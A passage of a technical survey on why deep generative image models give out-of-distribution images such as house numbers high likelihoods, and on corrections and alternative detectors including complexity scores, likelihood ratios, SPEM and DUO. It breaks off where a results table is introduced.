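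H(q) + KL(q, p) < H(p*) + KL(p*, p)

Of these four terms, training directly reduces only the last.

Even a model that fits its training distribution perfectly can give higher probability to images from another source. Suppose 10% of the training images come from a pool of 2^1000 equally likely plain pictures, and 90% from a pool of 2^9000 equally likely detailed ones. The average training image then takes about 8,200 bits to encode. Now suppose another source produces only the plain pictures. Its entropy is 1,000 bits and its KL divergence from the model is 3.3 bits, so its images take about 1,003 bits each. The model fits this source slightly worse than the training distribution, yet gives its images far higher probability than it gives most training images.

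In Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments, the Glow model trained on house numbers (SVHN) used 2.057 bits per dimension to encode them, so their entropy is at most that. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 used 2.389 for the same images, so at least roughly 0.33 bits per dimension come from its poor fit to house numbers. That is about 1,000 bits per image, which would be ample evidence that house numbers are unfamiliar if one could separate it from the entropy.

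The same calculation shows that Glow does not fit CIFAR-10 perfectly either. PixelCNN++ uses only 2.92 bits per dimension for those photographs, so at least 0.54 of Glow's 3.464 bits come from poor fit. These are minimum values, so we cannot use them to determine which dataset Glow fits worse.

The scores also do not prove that CIFAR-10 has the higher entropy, because a model's score gives an upper limit on a dataset's entropy but no lower limit. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem infer the difference from how complex the images look, and note that entropy is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. They add that if the model gave house numbers no density at all, the KL would be infinite and house numbers would score lower than the photographs, however simple they were. This does not happen in practice, so they accept that poor fit may be part of the explanation.

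The identity concerns averages, but a detector has to compare individual images. Let μ be the average amount by which a house number's log-likelihood exceeds a photograph's, and σ the standard deviation of that difference over random pairs. If μ is positive, Chebyshev's inequality gives

probability that the house number wins ≥ 1 − σ² / μ²

If σ is a third of μ, for example, the house number scores higher at least 89% of the time. Images from a simple dataset can score lower more often if their likelihoods, or those of the familiar images, vary widely.

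### Measuring complexity by compression

Entropy is a property of a whole distribution, so one cannot compute it for a single image. Serrà and colleagues instead used the image's size after lossless compression, divided by its number of pixel values. They compressed images from 12 datasets, ranging from flat colours to random noise, with PNG, JPEG2000 and the newer FLIF, and compared the results with the likelihoods from Glow and PixelCNN++.

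The correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on clothing. The extremes, flat colours and pure noise, probably inflate these correlations. But Lu and colleagues found the same pattern within the CIFAR-10 test set, where the rank correlation between simplicity, measured by JPEG file size, and likelihood under PixelCNN++ was 0.90.

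Serrà and colleagues also varied complexity directly. They averaged random noise over blocks of increasing size, from 1 by 1 to 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarged the result back to full size. The likelihood rose at each step. They attribute the rise to falling complexity, but averaging also lowers the variance. The standard deviation falls from about 74 grey levels to about 2, so the final images are close to mid-grey as well as flat. Copying a single pixel across each block instead of averaging would have kept the variance constant.

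A further experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that models assign higher density to simple images even when the training set contains few of them. They retrained models on only the tenth of the CIFAR-10 training photographs with the lowest density, which are the most complex. The retrained Glow ranked test photographs almost exactly as the original had. The retrained PixelCNN++ ranked them nearly the same as before, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.98 at two stages of training.

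They then trained the models on just one complex photograph. Glow's ranking still had a correlation of at least 0.84 with the original ranking. For iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels in order, the correlation was at least 0.94. For PixelCNN++ it was only 0.13, and the model seemed to rank images by their resemblance to the training photograph. Before any training, Glow's ranking already had a correlation of 0.48 with its later ranking, while the correlations for the other two models were close to zero. Part of Glow's preference therefore comes from its architecture.

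### Correcting for complexity

If complexity hides the useful part of the likelihood, subtracting it should help. Serrà and colleagues define the score

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / d − L(x)

where d is the number of pixel values and L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension. A higher S means that the image is more likely to be OOD. Suppose a photograph takes 3.4 bits per dimension under the model and 5 under the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3. The house number has the higher likelihood, but its S is −0.6 and the photograph's is −1.6, so the score correctly ranks the house number as less familiar.

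The compressor acts here as a second model, one not specialized in any kind of image. If c is the distribution it implies, with c(x) equal to 2 to the power of minus the compressed size, the average of S over a dataset q is

[KL(q, p) − KL(q, c)] / d

The entropy cancels, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out for likelihood ratios in general. The table gives the AUROC before and after the correction for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor.

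| OOD images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flat colour | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |

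This test used the training photographs themselves as the familiar images. With Glow, S also separated them slightly from new CIFAR-10 photographs (AUROC 0.618, where 0.5 is ideal), so some of the other values are probably a little too high. This bias is far too small to explain the change on house numbers.

Compressed size alone gave an AUROC of 0.077 against house numbers, almost the same as the likelihood. Neither measure can detect house numbers by itself, but the difference between them can. This shows that the likelihood depends on the training data as well as the complexity of the image, and that the effect of complexity had obscured the effect of the training data.

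Subtracting an image's compressed size can improve the ranking, but this does not prove that complexity itself causes the high likelihoods. Subtracting any quantity that rises and falls with the true cause could also improve it, and compressed size also reflects how predictable neighbouring pixels are. The result depends on the compressor too. For the same Glow trained on clothing and the same images, the corrected AUROC against handwritten digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

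The correction can also make detection worse. Using PNG as the compressor, Bomatter and colleagues applied it to their flow-matching models. For the model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against house numbers rose from 0.105 to 0.782. For a model trained on celebrity faces, it fell from 0.179 to 0.077 against house numbers and from 0.728 to 0.224 against CIFAR-10.

The compressor's inefficiency may be one reason, because its term, KL(q, c), remains in the average of S after the entropy cancels. If PNG wastes more bits on house numbers than on faces, the subtraction makes house numbers look more familiar than they should. The correction therefore works only if the compressor is about equally inefficient on both datasets, or less inefficient on the unfamiliar one, and nobody can check that in advance for images of an unknown kind.

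## Do odd modes cause the detection failure, and would a perfect model avoid it?

Odd modes do not cause models to give house numbers higher likelihoods than photographs. The blank modes of many models probably share a cause with that failure, since blank images and house numbers both have pixels that are easy to predict. The saturated modes of Du and Mordatch's energy-based model seem only to occur alongside it. A perfect model would avoid the failure if the true distribution of photographs gave no density to house numbers. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and nobody can test this directly.

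### Does the ranking depend on the modes?

A detector with a density threshold accepts any image whose density is above the threshold, however far the image is from a mode. In Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model, a uniform grey image takes about 5,500 fewer bits to encode than an average house number, so typical house numbers have densities far below the model's highest.

Moving a tiny share of the probability can turn almost any image into the global mode, so the mode is little evidence of how a model ranks other images. Whether the mode is a saturated picture or an ordinary photograph, the model could be a good or a bad detector.

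Like Lu and colleagues, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added random noise to images of house numbers. They scored these images with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on celebrity faces. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.001 to 0.02, the AUROC rose steadily, and it was close to 1 above about 0.01, which is less than three grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The noise made the house numbers harder to predict but did not change the models or their modes.

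Kim and Yoon caution against attributing this to the loss of recognizable content. Replacing OOD images with a constant colour also destroys their content but can make the failure worse.

Even among familiar images, those with more predictable pixels receive higher likelihoods. When Bomatter and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images together under their flow-matching model, simple images with constant backgrounds had the highest likelihoods. Both the most likely and the least likely images came from CIFAR-10. SVHN's house numbers score well because most are relatively simple, while the CIFAR-10 photographs vary widely in complexity.

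Modes can directly cause detection to fail when the OOD images resemble them. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the maximum-likelihood fit has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The fitted density has its mode at 0, although 0 is highly atypical of the data, so a detector would accept points near it. Flat-colour test images may be a similar case, but images of house numbers are not.

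Du and Mordatch's energy-based model had saturated modes, yet it ranked house numbers better than Glow did. This also suggests that odd modes need not ruin detection, but the evidence is weaker because the model's training chains did not converge. According to *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024), other researchers have argued that the training procedure of energy-based models gives them biases that help detection. If so, the model could rank images better without having a more accurate density.

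Wang and colleagues tested the accuracy of the same kind of model against a known distribution. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, treated it as the true distribution, and trained an energy-based model and PixelCNN++ on 80,000 of its samples. To make unusual images, they set half of the VAE's code to zero, which moves the code towards the centre of the noise distribution. The VAE assigned higher likelihoods to these images than to its ordinary samples.

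Both trained models also gave the unusual images higher scores on the whole, but the energy-based model separated the two groups much less than the VAE did. It therefore underestimated how likely the unusual images were relative to ordinary ones. The same error could explain why its AUROC on real house numbers is better than Glow's.

### The case for estimation error

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that detection fails because of errors in the models, not because it uses likelihood. They reason that even an infinite sample from the distribution behind CIFAR-10 should contain no house numbers. The true density would then be zero at every house number and positive at every image from that distribution. Any model that gives house numbers a high density must therefore have estimated it wrongly,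 and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

The typical-set explanation instead allows the true density to be high at house numbers, as long as their total probability is very small. Zhang and colleagues point out that the CIFAR-10 source could then produce house numbers, so no detector could perfectly separate them from CIFAR-10 images. A worse model could also detect OOD images better than the true distribution.

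They demonstrate the second consequence with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, which they treat as the true model. They trained a second Glow only briefly on 40,000 samples from the first, and it fitted new samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45 for the true model. But it distinguished them from celebrity faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96. This result is counterintuitive but possible, so it does little to refute the typical-set explanation.

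Their stronger argument is that a tiny error is enough to cause the failure. Suppose there are a million equally likely photographs and 10,000 house numbers, which have a true probability of zero. If a model assigns 1% of its probability to the house numbers, each of them has a probability of 0.000001 and each photograph has 0.00000099. Every house number is then more likely than every photograph, but the average negative log-likelihood of photographs rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255 nats. With 100 house numbers, assigning them 0.01% is enough, and the average rises by 0.0001 nats.

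The numbers are far more extreme for real images. If there are 2^9000 equally likely photographs and 2^7000 images of house numbers, the model only has to put about 2^−2000 of its probability on house numbers to make each one as likely as a photograph. Nobody would ever see a house number among its samples or detect the error from its average score on photographs.

Zhang and colleagues think real datasets could differ in size like this, because far more arrangements of pixels form a textured pattern than a smooth one. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) likewise notes that simple images can each have a high likelihood even if the model gives the whole set of them very little probability. *A Geometric Explanation* also agrees more with Zhang and colleagues than with the typical-set explanation.

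However, the same arithmetic applies to the true distribution. Suppose that the source of photographs does produce a house number, but only once in 10^100 images. With the numbers above, each house number would have about 2^1668 times the true probability of a photograph, so a perfect model would rank house numbers above photographs. In this example, a perfect model would avoid the error only if the overlap between the two sources were below about 2^−2000. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of no overlap is untestable.

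Le Lan and Dinh (2021) correctly object in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes the true density positive everywhere, but noise alone would rarely change the ranking. Suppose an image differs from every possible photograph by at least 10 grey levels at each of its 3,072 values. If the noise has a standard deviation of one level, the noise density at such a difference is at most e^−153,600 of its peak. An image's simplicity typically changes its log-density by only a few thousand nats, which is far too little to compensate.

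Some OOD sources would escape detection even without estimation error. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a standard Gaussian in two dimensions. Whenever a point's coordinates have opposite signs, they flip the sign of the second. The altered points occupy only two of the four quadrants, but each is as far from the centre as before, so its density is the same. The AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5 even with the true density. More generally, they prove that no score can detect every possible OOD source.

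### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh question whether low density is a good definition of an unusual input. An invertible formula can turn an image's pixel values into another set of numbers that contains the same information, so a sensible detector with unlimited data should make the same decisions with either set. A density threshold can make different decisions because, as in a normalizing flow, the density changes wherever the formula stretches or squeezes the space. In one dimension, the new density is the old one divided by the absolute value of the formula's slope.

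Take a standard normal variable, with a density of 0.399 at 0 and 0.000134 at 4. The first is e^8, or about 2,981, times the second, so a threshold between them flags only 4. Now replace each value x by the probability Φ(x) that the variable is at or below x. This function is invertible, and its slope at x is the original density p(x). The new density is

p(x) / p(x) = 1

everywhere between 0 and 1. The values 0 and 4 have become 0.5 and about 0.99997, and they have equal density. No probability has changed: the variable still exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000. But the function has squeezed the sparsely populated region around 4 into a very short interval, which raises its density.

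A similar transformation works in many dimensions if the density is positive throughout a suitable region. Replacing each value with its cumulative probability given the earlier values makes the distribution uniform over a cube. Every point then has the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish one point from another. Le Lan and Dinh also show that transforming only one coordinate can rank the points by density in almost any chosen order.

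The problem remains even if the distribution has to stay the same. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a transformation that swaps the densities of two chosen points without changing the distribution. A flow that maps photographs perfectly to Gaussian noise could therefore place a given photograph near the centre of the Gaussian or far from it. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives numerical examples in which a change of coordinates removes the low-density region that a detector would have used to find anomalies.

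Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of coordinates cannot make a zero density positive, because zero divided by any factor is still zero. The two papers are therefore consistent. Perfect densities separate photographs from house numbers in any coordinates if the two never overlap, but the ranking depends on the coordinates if both have positive density.

Andi Zhang (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, concludes that the failure is not a paradox, because the density of one distribution is unsuitable for comparing two distributions. The comparison requires the ratio of their densities, which does not change with the coordinates because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor.

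### What about 8-bit images?

The argument about coordinates does not apply directly to models that give probabilities to 8-bit images, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge. If we replace every image with its negative, each negative has the same probability as its original. PixelCNN++ assigns such probabilities and still gives higher ones to house numbers than to photographs, so the way densities change with the coordinates cannot explain that result.

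The argument also has limited force for a flow with dequantized pixels. The probability of an 8-bit image is the total probability of the small cube of noisy images that round down to it. An invertible change of coordinates may distort the cube but does not change the probability inside it.

How finely the image format divides up the colours can still matter. Suppose each pixel value of a nearly blank wall is equally likely to be any of three neighbouring grey levels. Each value then takes 1.58 bits to encode, compared with about 5.05 for a photograph whose prediction errors have a standard deviation of 8 levels. If the images have only 5 bits per value instead of 8, eight neighbouring levels become one. The wall can then take no bits at all, and the photograph takes about 2.05. The difference between them falls from about 3.5 bits per value to about 2, although the scenes are the same.

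Le Lan and Dinh illustrate the role of grouping with a picture of 15,625 pixels. Nearly all the pixels are spread evenly over 1,000 near-black colours. About one in 1,001 is white, and one in 10,000 has a particular dark grey. (The paper prints 1001^−3 as the share of white pixels, but the densities it gives match only if the share is 1/1001.)

In an image of white specks on black, white is as probable as each single near-black colour, so a threshold on probability can flag dark grey and accept white. A person would call the white pixels unusual because they in effect add up the probabilities of all the near-black colours, but that grouping doesn't follow from the individual probabilities.

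### The same images under different models

If two models trained on the same images rank another dataset differently, at least one of them must be wrong, because there is only one true distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues had already found such differences between model families, and Kirichenko and colleagues had found them after altering a flow's coupling layers.

*Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) changed the prior, the noise distribution from which a flow or VAE generates images. The prior is usually a single Gaussian, but many datasets consist of separate groups, such as shoes and shirts. A continuous invertible map cannot split one connected region of noise into separate pieces, so it tends to leave some density in the gaps between groups.

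They first trained small flows on two clusters of points in a plane and tested them on OOD points from the gap between the clusters. With a single Gaussian prior, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for points like the training data and −4.87 for the OOD points. With a prior of two separate Gaussians, the average for the OOD points was −40.11.

They then assigned trousers and sneakers to separate Gaussians before training models on images of both. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of handwritten digits, where higher means less likely.

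| Training images | Prior | VAE | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers and sneakers | one Gaussian | 1,648 | 1,372 |
| Trousers only | one Gaussian | 1,977 | 1,792 |
| Sneakers only | one Gaussian | 1,578 | 1,595 |
| Trousers and sneakers | two Gaussians | 2,822 | 2,680 |

The second Gaussian made the digits far less likely under both models, and they no longer scored higher than the clothing. The training images were unchanged, so this is clear evidence that the model affects the ranking.

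The gaps between groups do not fully explain the failure, because the models trained on a single kind of clothing, which needs only one Gaussian, still gave digits high likelihoods. Kamoi and Kobayashi suggest that separate Gaussians also move unfamiliar images out of the prior's high-density areas.

The method also lowered the likelihood of house numbers under models trained on part of CIFAR-10. But Kamoi and Kobayashi used only small subsets because full datasets would have needed many clusters. It is therefore uncertain whether changing the prior would be enough for a varied collection of photographs.

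### Do stronger models still fail?

Recent models still have the problem. Bomatter and colleagues' flow-matching model, trained on CIFAR-10, was almost as bad at detecting house numbers as the models Serrà and colleagues tested in 2019. Against celebrity faces, its AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing.

Resizing images can make a detector look much better than it is. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces to the size of the CIFAR-10 photographs, because enlarging the photographs would have blurred them and made the two datasets easy to tell apart. They cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on this pair fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the larger images instead of enlarging the smaller ones.

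The failure also occurs in speech models. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that continuous flows for speech synthesis can give unfamiliar inputs erroneously high likelihoods. They attribute this to a bias towards low-level structure over high-level coherence, similar to the bias in image models.

These results leave open whether better density estimation would help. Flow matching trains a network to predict a velocity accurately, not to maximize likelihood, so a newer image generator is not necessarily a more accurate density model. Comparisons within one model family are more informative, but they are not encouraging either. Schirrmeister and colleagues' fully connected Glow fitted clothing images much worse than the convolutional version but detected digits much better.

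Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++ to lower the probability of OOD images, and the likelihood of familiar images remained high. The network can therefore rank the two kinds of image much better than it does after ordinary training, as Kirichenko and colleagues had found for flows.

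## Can a likelihood be corrected into a usable detector?

Corrections to the likelihood can make it detect images of house numbers, but some corrected versions miss images more complex than the training data, which the raw likelihood usually detects. The most accurate detectors of 2026 rely on information from sources other than the likelihood. One method for flows gets nearly all its accuracy from a separately trained image classifier, and the best diffusion-based detectors measure how the network responds to a noisy copy of the image, without computing a likelihood.

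### Dividing by a second model

The complexity-corrected score in effect divides the model's probability by a compressor's. A likelihood ratio replaces the compressor with a second trained network b, called the background model:

score(x) = log p(x) − log b(x)

A high score means that the image looks familiar. As with the complexity correction, the entropy of a source q cancels from the average score, which leaves

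KL(q, b) − KL(q, p)

Training does not control either likelihood in the ratio for unfamiliar images. The ratio works if replacing the main model with the background model lowers the log-likelihood more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones, but nothing guarantees this.

Ren and colleagues proposed such a ratio in 2019. They trained the background model on the same images as the main model, but with some pixels changed at random. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) explains the reasoning. The method treats an image as independent background and semantic parts, so its density is the product of their densities. If the random changes destroy only the semantic part, the background model learns the background density, and the ratio isolates the semantic density. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh object that many images do not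 divide this way, and that no principle explains why random changes should leave a pure background.

Their own background model can see only nearby pixels. It predicts each pixel from those at most h rows above it and h columns to either side, using only pixels that come earlier in the order. With h = 3, that is 24 pixels. The main model is an ordinary PixelCNN, which can use all earlier pixels. They assume that its density factorizes as

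p_full(x) = p_local(x) × p_nonlocal(x) / Z

Dividing the full density by the local one therefore ranks images by the non-local factor alone, and the unknown constant Z does not affect the ranking. The table gives bits per dimension for both models with h = 3.

| Training images | Scored images | Full model | Local model | Local minus full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 0.13 |
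| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 3.33 | 3.35 | 0.02 |
| Clothing | Clothing | 2.78 | 2.89 | 0.11 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.50 | 1.49 | −0.01 |
| Clothing | Japanese characters | 2.48 | 2.44 | −0.04 |

Distant pixels help the full model predict new images like those it was trained on, but barely help it predict other images. House numbers have an advantage of 0.99 bits per dimension over photographs under the full model, but photographs lead by 0.13 bits per dimension in the ratio, or about 400 bits per image.

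The result depends on the window size h. As the window grows, the local model approaches the full one and the ratio becomes the same for every image. For the clothing models, the average ratio is higher for clothing than for digits by 0.35 bits per dimension at h = 1, 0.12 at h = 3 and 0.09 at h = 5. Although this gap is largest at h = 1, the AUROC could still be lower there if the ratios also vary more between images.

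In a flat image, each pixel's neighbours already determine its value, so the ratio should be near zero and this method should in principle flag the image. Schirrmeister and colleagues instead used a background model trained on a larger and more general collection of images, which requires extra data that the local model does not need.

### Weighing several statistics together

Density of states estimation, which Morningstar and colleagues introduced in 2020, computes several statistics of the trained model for each familiar image. The likelihood can be one of them. The method then estimates how common each combination of values is and flags images with rare combinations, so it does not assume in advance that either a low or a high likelihood is suspicious.

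Combining two statistics can make it possible to detect an unusual image that looks normal on each one alone. Suppose both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for familiar images, with a correlation of 0.9. An image with values of 1 and −1 is unremarkable on either statistic, but the difference between the two values is about 4.5 standard deviations from its mean of zero.

The gain in practice is modest. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compared detectors on all 12 pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and celebrity faces, with each dataset in turn as the familiar one. With Glow as the model, the average AUROC was 0.693 for density of states estimation, 0.701 for the typicality test and 0.698 for the ensemble score of Choi and colleagues. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, the ensemble score reached 0.760, well below the 1.00 that Choi and colleagues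 had reported.

### High density in only a few directions

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* combines the likelihood with the local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can change while remaining plausible under the model. A picture of a forest has many such directions, but a nearly blank picture has few, because most changes would add detail that does not belong.

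A region where images vary widely in only a few directions can have a very high density and still hold almost no probability, because its volume is tiny. Suppose a detailed photograph can vary with a standard deviation of 1 in 1,000 of its 3,072 directions and 0.01 in the rest, while a simple image has a standard deviation of 1 in only 500 directions and 0.01 in the rest. If both regions are Gaussian and hold the same probability, the simple region's peak density is higher by a factor of 100^500, or 10^1000. If the simple region instead holds only 10^−900 times the other's probability, its peak density is still 10^100 times as high, but the model would practically never generate an image from it.

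The method therefore flags an image if its density is low, or if its density is high and its dimension is low. The first condition detects complex images, as the raw likelihood does, and the second is meant to detect images of house numbers. Flat and heavily blurred images should also meet the second condition. Images with large clipped areas might too, if the model has learned that clipped pixels do not vary.

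Noise offers one way to measure the dimension. Let D be the number of pixel values and k the number of wide directions. Once added noise of standard deviation δ is much wider than the narrow directions but still much narrower than the wide ones, the density at the region's centre is proportional to

δ^−(D − k)

Doubling the noise then lowers the log-density by (D − k) log 2, which gives k.

Some familiar images are also simple photographs, and they too can combine high density with few directions. The thresholds have to accept these while rejecting equally simple OOD images. The two broadest comparisons from 2026, by Javid and colleagues and by Kim and Yoon, don't include this method, so they don't show how it ranks against newer detectors.

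### The corrections on the same flow

Most published AUROC values for these corrections come from different models and test sets. Kim and Yoon's results are more comparable because they computed all the scores from the same trained flows. They used Glow and ResFlow, a flow built from residual layers constrained to be invertible. The table shows the AUROC for CIFAR-10 and SVHN in both directions. The ratio is from Ren and colleagues. The Gaussian mixture, a later method by Osada and colleagues, fits three Gaussians to two statistics, the flow's noise term and the PNG file size.

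| Score | ResFlow: CIFAR-10 familiar, SVHN OOD | ResFlow: SVHN familiar, CIFAR-10 OOD | Glow: CIFAR-10 familiar, SVHN OOD | Glow: SVHN familiar, CIFAR-10 OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| Complexity-corrected (PNG) | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Typicality | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Background ratio | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
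| Kim and Yoon's method (SPEM) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The ratio and the complexity correction both fix the detection of house numbers (SVHN) as OOD. With Glow, however, they make detection much worse in the opposite case, where house numbers are familiar and the raw likelihood was nearly perfect. ResFlow avoids this problem for SVHN but not for handwritten digits. When digits are familiar and clothing is OOD, the AUROC falls from 0.98 with the raw likelihood to 0.34 with the complexity correction and 0.09 with the ratio. Kim and Yoon trained every background model by changing each pixel with a probability of 0.2, and a different rate might have given better results.

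The Gaussian mixture keeps its accuracy when the OOD images are more complex, because it can flag a deviation in either direction. But it doesn't help when the two datasets are about equally complex. For a ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10, the mixture's AUROC against celebrity faces was 0.41, compared with 0.63 for the raw likelihood. The mixture averaged 0.86 over all ten ResFlow pairs that Kim and Yoon tested, and the raw likelihood averaged 0.61.

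### Adding noise to unfamiliar-looking images

SPEM, which stands for Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation, extends Kim and Yoon's experiment with noisy house numbers. That experiment worked because noise sets a lower limit on code length. When one adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to images with entropy H and d pixel values, their entropy becomes at least

(d/2) log(e^(2H/d) + 2πeσ²)

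An average code length cannot fall below the entropy, and noise with σ = 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 alone requires at least 3.40 bits per dimension. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow gave CIFAR-10 test photographs 3.46 bits per dimension, so this minimum leaves house numbers almost no possible advantage. The model also fits noisy images poorly, which further increases their code length.

A real detector does not know which images to make noisy. SPEM decides with the help of ResNet-152, a classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet:

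1. Compute the classifier's internal features for every familiar training image and store them.
2. For a new image, find its highest cosine similarity λ to any stored image.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ), so that less familiar images get more noise.
4. Score the noisy image by its likelihood under the flow.

The final score is a likelihood, but the likelihood seems to contribute very little. When Kim and Yoon used λ alone as a detector, without the flow, it matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten ResFlow pairs. They do not claim that SPEM improves on it.

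They also tried discarding the image and giving the flow only the noise. This variant did about as well as SPEM and sometimes better, and they take this as evidence that entropy affects the flow's likelihoods more than content does. But the strength of the noise already encodes λ, and 3,072 noise values are enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 1.3%. A flow that assigns lower likelihood to stronger noise will therefore rank the images almost exactly as λ does. The experiment shows that the flow can measure noise, but the information about familiarity still comes from the classifier.

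To see whether the flow helps when similarity is less reliable, Kim and Yoon replaced λ with random values that separated familiar from OOD images with an AUROC of only 0.76. SPEM raised this to between 0.78 and 0.82. However, this is much worse than using the raw likelihood of the unmodified images, which scores above 0.99 with the same type of flow when SVHN is the familiar dataset, as it was here.

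SPEM's sensitivity to blur has only been tested on handwritten digits. For a model trained on clean digits, the AUROC was 0.997 for motion blur and 0.992 for altered brightness, but only 0.618 for rotation. Similarity alone gave 0.997, 0.983 and 0.620, so the flow made little difference here too.

### Examining one part of the input

A likelihood computed over the whole input can hide a local fault. Suppose 1% of the values in a 64 by 64 colour image each take 10 extra bits to encode. This raises the image's score by 0.1 bits per dimension, far less than the standard deviation of 0.81 that Karczewski and colleagues found among ordinary samples of that size.

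Cao and colleagues address this problem in continuous flows for speech, where the aim is to detect a single mispronounced phoneme. They first follow the path that the flow takes for the whole recording. Then, only for the purpose of the calculation, they set the velocity of everything outside the phoneme to zero. The phoneme's log-density now changes along the path at the rate

−Tr(J_S)

where J_S holds the derivatives of the phoneme's velocities with respect to its own values. A few random probes, usually fewer than ten, are enough to estimate this trace.

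The resulting local density has an unknown normalizing constant and could share ordinary likelihoods' bias towards low-level structure. Cao and colleagues therefore build their detectors from properties of the velocity field along the path, such as whether the flow locally contracts or expands. They report that these detectors beat likelihood-based ones on a real mispronunciation benchmark. They suggest the approach could also find faulty regions in generated pictures or medical scans. However, a result on speech is not evidence that it would correct the ranking of whole images.

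### Diffusion models without likelihood

A diffusion model's reconstruction error is a simple alternative to likelihood. To compute it, one adds noise to an image, lets the network remove it, and measures the difference between the result and the original. The network has learned to restore images like those in its training data, so the error should be larger for other kinds of images.

Javid and colleagues show why denoising error can fail as a detector for much the same reason as likelihood. For ideal denoisers, the average error on OOD images minus the average error on familiar images is the sum of two parts. The first is the difference in difficulty, meaning what this gap would be if each kind of image had its own denoiser. The second is the extra error from using the familiar images' denoiser on the OOD images. The second part is never negative, but the first can be strongly negative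 if the OOD images are simple. The two parts play the same roles as the entropy difference and the KL divergence in Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's identity.

For models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the extra error offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage that house numbers had from being easier to denoise. Reconstruction error alone had an AUROC of 0.148 and 0.122 for detecting house numbers.

DUO, Javid and colleagues' detector, adds a second signal. To see why this can help, suppose familiar values are always −1 or 1, OOD values are always 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The ideal denoiser for familiar values predicts the average of the possible originals, so it often predicts something near 0. Its average squared error is about 0.39 for OOD values and 0.45 for familiar ones, so error alone makes the familiar values look more unusual. But a noisy OOD value is often about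 equally compatible with −1 and 1, so the variance of the possible originals is higher on average for OOD values, at 0.61 compared with 0.45 for familiar ones.

This variance is proportional to how strongly the ideal denoiser's output changes when its input changes slightly. DUO measures the corresponding effect inside the network. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how the activations of one intermediate layer respond, and adds up the three largest eigenvalues of those responses. It then standardizes this sensitivity z_J and the reconstruction error z_R on familiar images and combines them:

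S = γ z_R + (1 − γ) z_J

A high S indicates an OOD image. Javid and colleagues use rotated and flipped copies of familiar images, instead of real OOD data, to choose γ and the layer.

Each signal does better where the other does worse. When CIFAR-10 is the familiar dataset and house numbers are the unfamiliar one, sensitivity alone scores 0.988 and reconstruction error alone scores 0.148. When the roles are reversed, sensitivity scores 0.861 and reconstruction error 0.993. DUO, which combines the two, scores 0.986 and 0.995 respectively, so it detects both simpler and more complex images for this pair of datasets.

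Other diffusion-based detectors in the same comparison also don't use likelihood. DDPM-OOD uses reconstruction errors from many noise levels. DiffPath (Heng et al., 2024) measures the speed and curvature of an image's path to noise. EigenScore, an earlier method that shares an author with DUO, directly measures the variance of the possible originals. The table gives the AUROC for five of the 12 pairs and the average over all 12.

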